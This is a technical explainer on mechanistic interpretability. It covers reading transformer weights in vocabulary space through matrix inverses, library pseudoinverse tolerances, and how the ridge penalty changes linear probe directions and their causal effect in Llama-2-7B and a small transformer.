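The logit lens can apply the unembedding to a hidden state without inverting anything, but many other vectors in a transformer are not the kind that the unembedding accepts. For example, each unit in a feed-forward block has a key vector and a value vector. The unit takes the inner product of the hidden state with its key, and the larger the result, the more of its value it adds to the residual stream. The lens can read values directly because they are added to the residual stream. Keys are only used in inner products with hidden states, so finding which tokens a key corresponds to requires working backwards from those inner products.

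Attention heads pose the same problem. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each available position, and attends to the positions whose keys have a large inner product with the query. It then collects a third vector, again called a value, from those positions.

### Keys in vocabulary space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, worked out a way to read all of these weights as tokens, mainly in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. Write E for that matrix with one column per token, so that xE is the list of lens scores for a hidden state x (ignoring normalization). If some matrix E′ satisfies EE′ = I, then for any key y

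x · y = (xE)(E′y)

E′ is a right inverse of E. The identity turns an inner product of two unreadable vectors into an inner product of two lists over the vocabulary. The first list is readable, so Dar and colleagues expected the second to be readable too. They used the same method to turn attention heads into tables of token pairs. One head in layer 20 gave high scores to pairs such as "on" with "behalf" and "during" with "periods".

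E has far more columns than rows, so it has infinitely many right inverses. The pseudoinverse E⁺ is the usual choice. Dar and colleagues instead used the transpose Eᵀ, which is not a right inverse unless E stretches every direction by the same amount. The transpose gives inner products and the pseudoinverse gives coefficients, and these differed considerably in the earlier example with tea, milk and chai.

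Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because people read only the top few dozen of the 50,257 tokens, and the identity holds only for complete lists. To measure the error from truncation, they defined a "keep-k" test. It computes both lists, xE and E′y, sets all but the k largest entries of each to zero, takes the inner product of the results, and compares it with the true x · y. With 300 random vectors and k = 1,000, about 2 percent of the vocabulary, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudoinverse.

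The singular value decomposition suggests why the gap can be so large. Only tokens that appear in both shortened lists contribute to the product. E multiplies each component of x by a singular value, and Eᵀ does the same to y, so the same strong directions dominate both lists. E⁺ instead divides by the singular values, which gives weak directions more weight in the list for y, so the two lists can keep different tokens.

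Dar and colleagues then tried k from 10 to 500 with random vectors, feed-forward values and hidden states. In GPT-2 Medium, the transpose did better than the pseudoinverse for all three, though only slightly for hidden states. When they raised k further, up to 30,000, the pseudoinverse eventually did better, except that the transpose kept working well for hidden states. In GPT-2 Large, the pseudoinverse's score rose and fell repeatedly as k grew, but was above the transpose's at most values. They still recommended the transpose for that model because it was more predictable, and did not explain why the pseudoinverse's score fluctuated.

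Dar and colleagues also argue for the transpose on the grounds that it answers a simpler question. Eᵀy is the list of inner products between the key and every token's vector, so it shows which tokens the key would respond to, and computing it requires no inversion.

The two candidates are also the ends of a single range. The ridge version of the inverse is

E′ = Eᵀ(EEᵀ + λI)⁻¹

At λ = 0 this is the pseudoinverse, if EEᵀ is invertible. As λ grows, it approaches a multiple of the transpose, whose scale doesn't affect a ranking. Choosing the transpose is therefore equivalent to choosing an extremely strong penalty, and the keep-k test compared only the two extremes. Dar and colleagues say other variants may work better.

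Another experiment in the same paper used the exact pseudoinverse. It converted hidden states from GPT-2 Medium into token scores, converted those scores into hidden states for a smaller GPT-2, and fed them to three layers fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Three of eleven random seeds reached about 70 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The argument against E⁺ doesn't apply here because the list of token scores passes from one model to the other without being truncated.

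Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study CLIP, a model that links images and text. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they argue that ranking tokens or concepts by similarity gives incomplete readings. If a direction means "a red apple" and the available concepts include only "red" and "apple", the top match will be one or the other. They instead solve for coefficients that combine a few concepts, which adds a sparsity setting.

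### A truncated pseudoinverse for queries, keys and values

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, inverted attention matrices to find out what a small model looks for when it reasons. They gave it five rules and a question, such as

C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E | A>F

and trained it to write out the chain A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F, followed by 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if it doesn't. The model has two layers with one attention head each, no feed-forward blocks, and hidden states of 128 numbers. It trained on 3,072 examples out of hundreds of billions of possible ones and solved practically all of the 1,024 held-out examples.

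Suppose the model has just output "A>". It must then find the rule that starts with A and copy what follows. According to Maltoni and Ferrara, the first layer copies each rule's first letter two places forward, so the hidden state at B in "A>B" holds both A and B. The second layer's head then matches on A and retrieves B. If that account is right, the key at B's position should encode A and the value should encode B, although both are computed from the same hidden state.

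The lens can't read a key or value directly, because the matrices W_K and W_V have moved the information into other coordinates. Maltoni and Ferrara map it back. They take the singular value decomposition of the matrix W (W_Q, W_K or W_V), and add up the singular values from the largest down until the running total reaches a chosen fraction of the full sum. That fixes k. They invert only those k values,

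W_k⁺ = Σ (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ for i = 1 to k

then apply W_k⁺ to the query, key or value and pass the result through the logit lens.

Truncation has an unusual job here. With a single head, W is a square 128-by-128 matrix, typically of full rank. As Maltoni and Ferrara point out, its exact inverse would simply return the original hidden state. The key and the value would then give identical readings. With truncation, and leaving aside any bias terms, the singular values cancel:

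W_k⁺Wh = Σ (vᵢ · h) vᵢ for i = 1 to k

So the method deletes the 128 − k directions that W stretches least from the hidden state, then applies the ordinary lens. This calculation does not risk amplifying noise, so the purpose of the cutoff is to separate what the head reads from what it ignores. The cutoff accounts for all of the difference between the three readings.

For W_Q and W_V, Maltoni and Ferrara found the best thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85, which keeps about 50 directions. For W_K they needed 0.95 to 0.99, or about 110 directions. They don't say what made these ranges the best or show results at other thresholds, and they note that choosing the threshold automatically needs further work. They apply the threshold to the sum of the singular values, while many programs use the sum of their squares, which changes how many directions are kept. If 128 singular values fell in equal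 steps toward zero, a threshold of 0.8 would keep 72 directions using the plain sum and 54 using the squares.

On 4,096 new examples, the expected letter almost always ranked first. Its average rank was 1.006 for queries, 1.040 for keys and 1.000 for values when the model was completing a rule, and the figures were similar when the model was linking one rule to the next.

The result for values is the most informative. The plain lens usually ranks the copied letter first (average rank 1.072), so getting B from the value means that the truncation removed A and left B. The result for keys is weaker evidence. The truncation keeps 110 of 128 directions, so the reading is probably close to the plain lens's reading of the same hidden state, which already ranks A first.

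A more basic difficulty is that attention scores depend only on the product of W_Q and W_K, so what the head does doesn't fully determine the singular values of either matrix. Multiplying one row of W_Q by ten and dividing the matching row of W_K by ten leaves every score the same, but it can push a direction above the cutoff in one matrix and below it in the other. A direction that looks negligible in W_Q may matter a great deal because the matching weights in W_K are large. Dar and colleagues avoid this problem by interpreting the product.

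Besides the decoding, Maltoni and Ferrara's account of how the model reasons rests on measurements of where the second layer's head attends. On average, 99.2 percent of its attention went to the expected position when it completed a rule and 99.8 percent when it linked two rules. These measurements don't depend on a cutoff, but the claim about which letter each matrix extracts still does.

Most models split attention into many heads, so each head's matrices are far from square. In GPT-2 Medium, a head maps 1,024 numbers to 64, so even the full pseudoinverse can recover at most 64 directions of the hidden state. The three readings can therefore differ without further truncation, although Maltoni and Ferrara suggest truncation may still help. They also caution that their small model suits the lens unusually well because it is shallow and shares its input and output embeddings.

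### Recovering fillers and roles

Unlike the researchers in both of those studies, Zhang and McCoy (2026) had a correct answer to compare the inverse with in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, because they started from an explicit hypothesis about how hidden states store structure.

The hypothesis is that hidden states are tensor product representations, an idea that goes back to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Such a representation splits a structure into fillers (the contents) and roles (the places they occupy). In the sequence 2, 1, 7 the fillers are the digits and the roles are first, second and third. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, and the whole sequence is the sum

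T = f₂ ⊗ r_first + f₁ ⊗ r_second + f₇ ⊗ r_third

Adding up the digit vectors alone would give 2, 1, 7 and 7, 1, 2 the same code, but the roles distinguish them. To recover a filler, one multiplies T by an unbinding vector, whose inner product is 1 with that filler's role and 0 with every other role, so the other terms in the sum vanish. Unbinding vectors exist as long as the role vectors are linearly independent.

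Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder to imitate a network's hidden states in this form:

h ≈ W t + b

where t is the table T written out as one long vector, and training sets the fillers, the roles, W and b. They first tried it on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. When they gave the networks' decoders the imitated state in place of the real one, the output was still correct 99.97 percent of the time on average.

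Running the encoder backwards turns it into a probe. One subtracts b from a hidden state, inverts W to recover t, unbinds the role of interest, and checks which filler the result matches best. These steps are linear, so together they form a linear probe that needs no training on labels for that position. Inverting W is the hard step because, in the recurrent networks, t has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the hidden state usually has only 256.

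Having too few equations was only part of the problem. In an early experiment, Zhang and McCoy used a hidden state of 400 numbers and a 20-by-20 table, so that W was square and in principle invertible. The inverse recovered t correctly from the encoder's own output, Wt + b, but failed on the real hidden states, even though these were closely correlated with that output. Many of W's singular values were almost zero.

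Zhang and McCoy compare inverting W to an ill-posed regression. The encoder's own output contains only rounding error, so the inverse undoes W. A real hidden state also contains whatever the encoder failed to imitate. This remainder acts as noise, so the inversion can fail even when the encoder closely approximates the hidden state.

They therefore used the ridge penalty, under the name Tikhonov regularization:

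t = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ(h − b)

and report that setting λ correctly was crucial. (A second ridge penalty, in the calculation of the unbinding vectors, gave no trouble, and they left it at 0.1 throughout.)

To find λ, they took 128 hidden states with known fillers and roles and searched for the value that minimized the mean squared error between the recovered t and the encoder's t. They used a ternary search on the exponent, starting with the range from 10⁻¹² to 10¹². Each round compares the errors at the two points that divide the range into thirds, at first 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴, and discards the outer third next to the point with the larger error. After 16 rounds, this narrows λ down to within about 10 percent. The search assumes that the error has a single minimum, and could settle on the wrong one if there were two.

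### Calibration, or building in the answer?

Tuning λ against the known encodings is circular for some conclusions, but as a way of building a probe it is ordinary calibration, like adjusting a scale with known weights. In the three-component example from the start, λ = 0.0002 gave nearly the true value, but nothing in the data singled it out. Zhang and McCoy's 128 examples supply the information needed to choose λ. Because λ is a single number, it can't store which of 20 tokens comes third in a sequence that the search never saw. Accuracy on held-out sequences is therefore evidence that the information is in the representation and that the encoder describes roughly where.

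On that measure, the constructed probes did well, but not in every case. In a recurrent network that copies sequences, they identified 93 to 100 percent of tokens, depending on position, while trained probes identified nearly all. In an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, they identified 72 percent of tokens at the fifth position, compared with 85 percent for a trained probe. Zhang and McCoy also ran the test on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In the embedding model ModernBERT, the constructed probe picked the right subject from 77 occupations in 90 percent of sentences, and the trained probe did so in 99 percent.

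Treating the closeness of the recovered t to the encoding as evidence for the hypothesis is circular, because the search picks the λ that makes hidden states look as much as possible like tensor products with the roles the researchers specified. Someone who preferred another set of roles could train a second encoder and tune a second λ toward it. A fair comparison would give each scheme its own search, score each on held-out data, and include a scheme that ought to fail, such as one with the fillers shuffled among sequences. Applying the tuned λ to ordinary prose calls for the same kind of check, since the encoder's misfit may be much larger there than on sentences from a fixed template.

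Some of Zhang and McCoy's evidence doesn't involve λ. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one prompt with the corresponding state from another and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Zhang and McCoy built the replacement from the encoder, by adding the predicted difference between, say, "linguist" as subject and "actor" as subject. This uses W only in the forward direction. Across layers and positions, the effects of these replacements correlated with those of real patches at above 0.999 in all three language models. The claim that the encoder captures differences that affect behavior therefore doesn't depend on inverting W, though the constructed probes do.

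### The cutoff in a library call

A researcher who uses "the pseudoinverse" has usually also chosen a truncation, because the software discards singular values below a tolerance. Without this cutoff, the tiny numbers that rounding produces in place of exact zeros would ruin the result. The default tolerance varies widely between libraries.

When computing a pseudoinverse, NumPy by default discards singular values at or below 10⁻¹⁵ times the largest. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.pinv* sets the cutoff at the largest singular value times the length of the matrix's longer side times ε, the relative spacing of numbers in the format used (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision). SciPy uses the same rule, as does the Array API, a standard meant to make libraries agree, but NumPy follows it only if the user passes "rtol=None" explicitly. JAX's cutoff is ten times PyTorch's, and an NVIDIA GPU routine modelled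 on NumPy's uses 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁵.

Suppose the singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.01 from the three-component example belonged to a single-precision matrix with 50,257 rows, as many as GPT-2 has tokens. With no tolerance specified, the same data would give:

| Library | Cutoff, relative to the largest singular value | Third component (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 0.00001 | 3 |
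| PyTorch, SciPy | 0.006 | 3 |
| JAX | 0.06 | 0 |

The default cutoff also depends on the software version and the number format. An earlier release of PyTorch's *torch.linalg.pinv* used 10⁻¹⁵, so unchanged code can give a different answer after an update. Converting the matrix to double precision lowers PyTorch's current cutoff by a factor of about 500 million. If the weights came in bfloat16, they still contain rounding errors of up to 0.4 percent after conversion, but the cutoff is based on the new format and doesn't reflect those errors.

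NumPy's default has the opposite risk. In single precision, a singular value that should be zero may come out at about 10⁻⁸ times the largest. That is far above the 10⁻¹⁵ cutoff, so NumPy keeps the value and divides by it.

The documentation for PyTorch's older *torch.pinverse* routine warns that the pseudoinverse is not necessarily continuous in the entries of the matrix. The continuity mentioned earlier holds only for a fixed matrix. If the matrix changes so that a singular value shrinks toward zero, the reciprocal used in the pseudoinverse grows without limit, then drops to 0 when the singular value reaches zero. A tolerance moves that jump to the cutoff. In PyTorch's row of the table, the reciprocal is about 167 for a singular value just above 0.006 and is set to 0 for one just below it.

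These defaults guard against rounding errors but don't account for how well the equation describes the model. For a square matrix of the size in Zhang and McCoy's failed experiment, PyTorch's single-precision cutoff is about 0.005 percent of the largest singular value. A direction whose singular value is slightly above that cutoff is kept, and it can magnify the encoder's misfit up to 20,000 times as much as the strongest direction does. Dar and colleagues likewise describe E⁺ as the pseudoinverse without giving a cutoff, so readers can't tell how many directions it kept or whether another cutoff would have smoothed out the zigzag in GPT-2 Large. Reporting the number of singular values kept, and the sizes of the last one kept and the first one dropped, would take a single line of code.

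## Linear probes and the strength of the ridge penalty

Training a linear probe by least squares requires inverting the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much the states vary in each direction. In Llama-2-7B, the states vary more than a million times as much in some directions as in others, so this inversion can greatly amplify errors. The ridge penalty λ limits the amplification. It can have a large effect on the probe's direction even when it has little effect on the probe's predictions. Researchers interpret this direction as the place where a model stores a property, and use it to steer the model's output.

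### The weight on each principal direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive a simple formula for how λ changes the direction. They subtract the averages from the hidden states and the target, then describe each hidden state by its coordinates along the principal directions, which are the singular directions of the centered data matrix X. These directions are perpendicular, and the coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset.

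Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each direction. Write z for a text's coordinate along one direction and f for its target value. The probe's weight w on that direction minimizes

Σ (wz − f)² + λw²

over the n texts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ zf / (Σ z² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Least squares is the case λ = 0. The ratio of the ridge weight to the least-squares weight is variance / (variance + λ/n), which is the ridge filter factor again, since σ² is n times the variance.

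In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has some chance covariance with it, typically about the product of the two standard deviations divided by √n. Least squares divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so the weight grows without limit as that variance approaches zero. Ridge divides by at least λ/n, so the weight shrinks toward zero instead.

An invented example has 8,000 texts and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The medium direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and the other two directions covary with it only by chance, by typical amounts.

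| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 | Relative weight, λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 |
| Medium, related | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Loud, unrelated | 25,000 | 1.77 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 1.77 |

With least squares, the quiet direction accounts for 95 percent of the squared length of the weight vector. But its coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it moves the predictions by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the medium direction. A researcher who interprets the weight vector is therefore looking mostly at noise, and checking the predictions will not reveal the problem. A real hidden state may have thousands of such directions.

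As λ becomes very large, the variance in the denominator stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. Emneby and colleagues point out that a high-variance direction with zero covariance therefore gets zero weight, so ridge doesn't simply favor whatever varies most. In a sample, though, a high-variance direction can have a large covariance by chance. In the last column of the table it outweighs the real signal, so too strong a penalty can also produce a misleading direction.

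For two classes labelled 0 and 1, with a share p of the texts in class 1, the covariance between hidden state and label is

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the two classes. The limit for large λ is therefore the difference of means. A logistic probe, which predicts the probability of a class instead of a number, has the same limit. Researchers often use the difference of means as a probe in its own right and describe it as having no regularization, because it has no λ to set. In fact it has the direction of a ridge probe with an infinitely strong penalty, just as the transpose that Dar and colleagues used to read GPT-2's keys was the strong-penalty limit of the pseudoinverse.

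### Swapping birth years in Llama-2-7B

The formula shows how λ changes the probe's direction, but not which direction the model uses. To find that out, Emneby and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B with the name of each of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token is the digit for the decade. Their probes predict the person's true birth year, rescaled to a variance of 1, from the 4,096-dimensional hidden state in layer 8 at the last token of the name.

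They tested each probe's direction with an interchange intervention. This takes a base person, say someone born in the 1920s, and a source person born in the 1980s, and replaces the base's coordinate along a unit direction v with the source's:

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

If the model uses v to represent birth year, the swap should move its answer from the 1920s toward the 1980s. The expected decade, which measures this shift, is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's actual decade. Every swap uses a coordinate that some real name produces, which reduces the risk of putting the model in a state that never normally occurs and getting a response it would not otherwise give.

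For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimize the intervention loss, regardless of how well the direction predicts the target. The result indicates how much a swap along a single direction can achieve. They also fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, which had λ = 10,000.

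| Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

Swapping along the least-squares direction gave an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, so it did nothing useful. The square root of the loss gives a typical error of 3.7 decades for least squares, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for the reference. Even the best direction therefore gives only partial control over the model's answer.

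Prediction loss gives exactly the reverse ranking. The reference direction explains only about 31 percent of the variance in birth years, whereas least squares explains 93 percent on the data used to fit it. The second figure overstates how well least squares predicts, because with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples it would explain about half the variance of purely random numbers. Testing on held-out data would have exposed the problem here. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

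The formula accounts for the size of the difference. With λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, λ/n is 1.25, so ridge adds 1.25 to the variance of every principal direction before dividing. A direction with a variance of 0.021 therefore keeps less than 2 percent of its least-squares weight, while one with a variance of 3.83 keeps 75 percent. The direction with the highest variance, 25,570, gets little weight in the ridge probe because its covariance with birth year is small relative to its variance.

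Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the quiet directions contained noise. They used half the prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure each direction's covariance with birth year. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 outside that range, so the 120 outside it include many real relationships. Most directions, however, show no sign of a relationship with birth year.

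Directions that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. Another distributed alignment search, restricted to the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights, found no combination that changed the output as intended. But those directions hold only 35 percent of the probe's squared weight, so most of the probe remains untested.

### When held-out data favor the wrong probe

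The other experiment in *Pretty Linear Liars* shows that choosing λ by cross-validation, as the Llama result might suggest, can fail. Cross-validation scores each setting on data that the fit didn't use. The experiment uses a small transformer, with four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers, that Shai and colleagues had trained to predict the output of a random process. The process moves among three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The observer needs only this belief to predict the next symbol as well as possible. Shai and colleagues had shown that linear probes recover the belief almost perfectly, but had not tested whether the transformer uses the directions they found.

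In this setup, Emneby and colleagues eliminated sampling noise by running all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols and weighting each by its exact probability. They also knew the correct next-symbol probabilities for any belief. To test a probe, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that would move the probe's reading from one belief to another, then compared the transformer's output with the correct probabilities for the new belief. Distributed alignment search was again the reference, this time with two directions, because three probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in two independent ways.

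| Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

(The λ of 0.1 isn't comparable with 10,000, because each sequence counts according to its small probability and not as one full example.)

Least squares is about forty times better than ridge at predicting the belief, but its intervention loss is about a hundred times higher. On held-out sequences, least squares had a loss of 0.00043 and ridge 0.0049, a factor of eleven. A researcher using cross-validation would therefore still have chosen least squares, and ended up with a direction that has virtually no effect on the output.

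Cross-validation penalizes covariances that don't repeat in new data. The ones in this experiment do repeat, so the quiet directions contain real information about the belief, though the transformer doesn't use that information. Emneby and colleagues don't explain where it comes from, but they probed the hidden state at the final normalization, just before the unembedding, which suggests an explanation. With three symbols, the unembedding can respond to at most three of the 64 directions. The next-symbol probabilities depend linearly on the belief, but logits are logarithms of probabilities, so the directions the unembedding responds to hold a curved version of the belief. A linear probe confined to them gives a distorted reconstruction, as both the ridge probe and the reference did. Least squares can correct the distortion by using small variations in directions that don't affect the output.

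One principal direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, holds 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ is smaller than the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1, so it may contain only rounding residue. PyTorch's default cutoff in single precision would drop this direction from a pseudoinverse, while NumPy's would keep it. Dropping it would not fix the probe, because almost all of the remaining weight lies in six other directions. A search over all seven found nothing that affected the output.

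### Limits of choosing λ by intervention

Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of λ values and keeping the one whose direction has the most accurate effect on the output. Their evidence comes from one language model and one small transformer. It covers only probes that predict continuous quantities, whereas most probes classify. The derivation shows why least squares tends to go wrong, but doesn't guarantee that any ridge probe will find the direction the model uses.

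They also chose λ by the intervention loss and then reported that loss on the same data, which makes the ridge results look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. The bias is probably small, because they chose among only a dozen probes, each fitted without intervention data, and the loss fell by almost half. The selection also partly explains the 26° angle to the reference, because the reference minimizes the same loss. They chose layer 8 because interventions with ridge probes worked best there, so they compared the methods at the layer that suited ridge.

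For Llama, the paper gives held-out prediction losses only for least squares and the selected ridge probe, so it is unclear whether cross-validation over the whole range would have picked a λ near 10,000 anyway. If it had, choosing λ by intervention would have been unnecessary in the Llama experiment, the more realistic of the two.

The method also needs a correct answer to compare the output with. When birth years are swapped, that answer is the source person's decade, which is known. For a property such as sarcasm, a researcher would first have to decide what change in the model's text counts as success. The variance along the probe's direction can't replace this comparison, because it keeps rising with λ, so choosing λ by variance would always select the strongest penalty.

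### Decoder weights and the location of a signal

Neuroscientists encountered a related problem when they trained linear decoders on brain recordings and mapped the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. A map of the weights can therefore mislead someone about where a brain function originates. One of their examples is a surgeon who needs to know this when deciding where to remove tissue.

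A later brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates the point with two features. One is the target minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Adding them recovers the target exactly, so the best decoder gives both a weight of 1, even though the second has no relation to the target. Unlike the chance covariances in the Llama experiment, this weight doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because the second feature cancels the noise in the first.

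Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how each feature varies with the decoded signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* gives the formula as

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where W contains the decoder's weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data and Σₛ is the covariance of the target. If the target and the noise in the example are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, the pattern is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

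For least squares, this conversion undoes the matrix inversion and returns the covariances with the target, up to scale. The activation pattern of a least-squares probe therefore has the same direction as the weights of a ridge probe with an infinite penalty, and for two classes both point along the difference of means. Intermediate penalties give weights between the least-squares weights and this limit. In the two-feature example, a ridge decoder gives the noise feature 1/(1 + λ/n) times the weight of the other feature, so the ratio is 1 for least squares, ½ when λ equals n, and close to 0 for a very large λ.

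This suggests an objection to Emneby and colleagues' comparison. A weight vector describes how to read a quantity from a hidden state, and perhaps we shouldn't expect it to work for changing that quantity. On this view, a fairer test of least squares would make the swap along its activation pattern. They didn't report that test separately, but they did try very large penalties, which approach the same direction, and this partly answers the objection. In Llama, the ridge direction moved away from the reference again once λ went well above 10,000, and the intervention loss rose. The pure covariance direction therefore seems better than least squares but worse than a moderate penalty, perhaps because of chance covariances in directions with very high variance, as in the table of invented weights.

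### Default penalties and feature scaling

Researchers who fit a classifier often use a ridge penalty without choosing one. According to scikit-learn's documentation, `sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression` applies an L2 (ridge) penalty by default, with C = 1.0. C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a larger C means a weaker penalty. The documentation now recommends turning the penalty off by setting C to infinity instead of using `penalty=None`, which is due for removal in version 1.10.

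The program sums the loss over all examples, which is equivalent to minimizing the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1/(nC), where n is the number of examples. At the default C = 1, λ is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.0001 for 10,000, so the default penalty gets weaker relative to the average loss as the dataset grows.

Logistic probes need a penalty more than regression probes do. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that if a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, making the weights larger always lowers the loss, so an unpenalized fit has no finite solution. They tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a perfect boundary in 152 of the 168 cases. In such cases, the result of an unpenalized fit depends on when the program stops, and stopping early is itself a form of regularization.

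The effect of C, like that of λ in regression, depends on the scale of the hidden states, which can differ between layers. Many researchers therefore standardize the features by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so the effect of a given C or λ is more comparable between layers and models.

Standardizing each coordinate doesn't remove low-variance directions, because these are usually combinations of many coordinates. If two standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.9998, each has a variance of 1, but their principal directions have variances of 1.9998 and 0.0002. Least squares can still put a huge weight on the low-variance direction, which is the difference between the two coordinates.

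Standardizing the features also changes the direction a probe approaches as the penalty grows. To add the direction of a probe fitted on standardized features to a hidden state, researchers first have to convert it back to the original coordinates by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. For large λ, the converted direction approaches the difference of means with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. Researchers who report "a strongly penalized probe" without mentioning standardization therefore leave its direction ambiguous.

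### Choosing λ by validation accuracy

Gao and colleagues propose searching for the penalty strength λ instead of using the default. For each model, layer and concept, they standardize the hidden states, try 100 values of λ from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. If values tie, they use the largest, which gives the strongest penalty.

Probes with a tuned ridge penalty λ were more accurate on average than both probes with the default λ = 1/n and the difference of means, in tests on six language models and six datasets, including sarcastic headlines and hate speech. At the best layer, the tuned probes averaged 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with 83.6 for the default and 82.7 for the difference of means. The benefit varied a great deal. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, tuning raised accuracy on hate speech from 68.3 to 75.9 percent,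 but on statements about cities the default was already above 99 percent.

Tuning also made the directions more repeatable. Gao and colleagues refitted the probes 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median across models and datasets was 0.90 (about 26°) for tuned probes and 0.81 (about 36°) for the default. Any two refits share about 80 percent of their examples, so the similarity would probably be lower with entirely new data. The difference of means was less accurate than the tuned probes but more stable on average. Stability is therefore not enough to choose a probe, since a fixed direction that ignores the data would be perfectly stable.

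None of these measurements shows whether the model uses the direction. Gao and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate in their steering experiment, but they measure success by the probe's own output. They calculate how far to move the hidden state along the probe's direction for the probe to output a probability of 0.9999, make that change, and count how often the probe gives the desired reading. A direction with no effect on the model's text would also pass this test.

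They also used a language model to judge the text that steering produced. They ran 100 movie-review prompts with three random seeds each, and 160 of the 300 cases gave valid text for every method compared. In these, steering with the tuned probes raised the strength of the target sentiment from 1.74 to 2.88 on a scale of 1 to 10, while a competing method raised it to 2.14. This is evidence that the tuned directions have some effect on the output. It doesn't show that validation accuracy selects the right λ, because the comparison didn't include directions with other penalties.

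Gao and colleagues support their method with a mathematical analysis in which λ affects the ratio of signal to noise in the learned direction. The analysis assumes that features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Such data have no low-variance directions, so the analysis doesn't address the problem that Emneby and colleagues describe. The two papers are compatible. Tuning λ on validation data improves prediction over the default, but results from the small transformer show that the better predictor can still be the one with no effect.

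Validation accuracy is a reasonable criterion for choosing the penalty if the claim is only about prediction. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They standardized the features and chose among eight penalties, from 0.25 to 32, by performance on held-out sentences of the same type. The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in established English benchmarks better than the models' own sentence probabilities did, and generally also in six other languages. Because these benchmark sentences were not used to choose the penalty, the result is good evidence that information about grammaticality is present in the hidden states. Testing whether the models use the probes' directions when they write would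 require an intervention.

### Difference of means on medical questions

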